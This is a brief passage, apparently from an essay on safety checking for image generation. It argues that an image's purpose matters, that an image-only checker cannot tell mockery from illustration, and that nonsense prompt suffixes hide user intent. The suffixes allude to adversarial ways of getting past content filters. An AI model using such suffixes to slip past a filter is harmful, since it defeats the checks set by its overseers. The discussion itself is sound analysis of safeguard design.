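The purpose of a picture also matters. The same image might mock a religion on a poster and illustrate a history of religious mockery in a textbook. A checker that examines only the image can't distinguish the two, but the user's purpose may be clear from a plainly worded prompt. It isn't clear from a nonsense suffix, and if a prompt-writing tool added the suffix, the user may not have intended the result.
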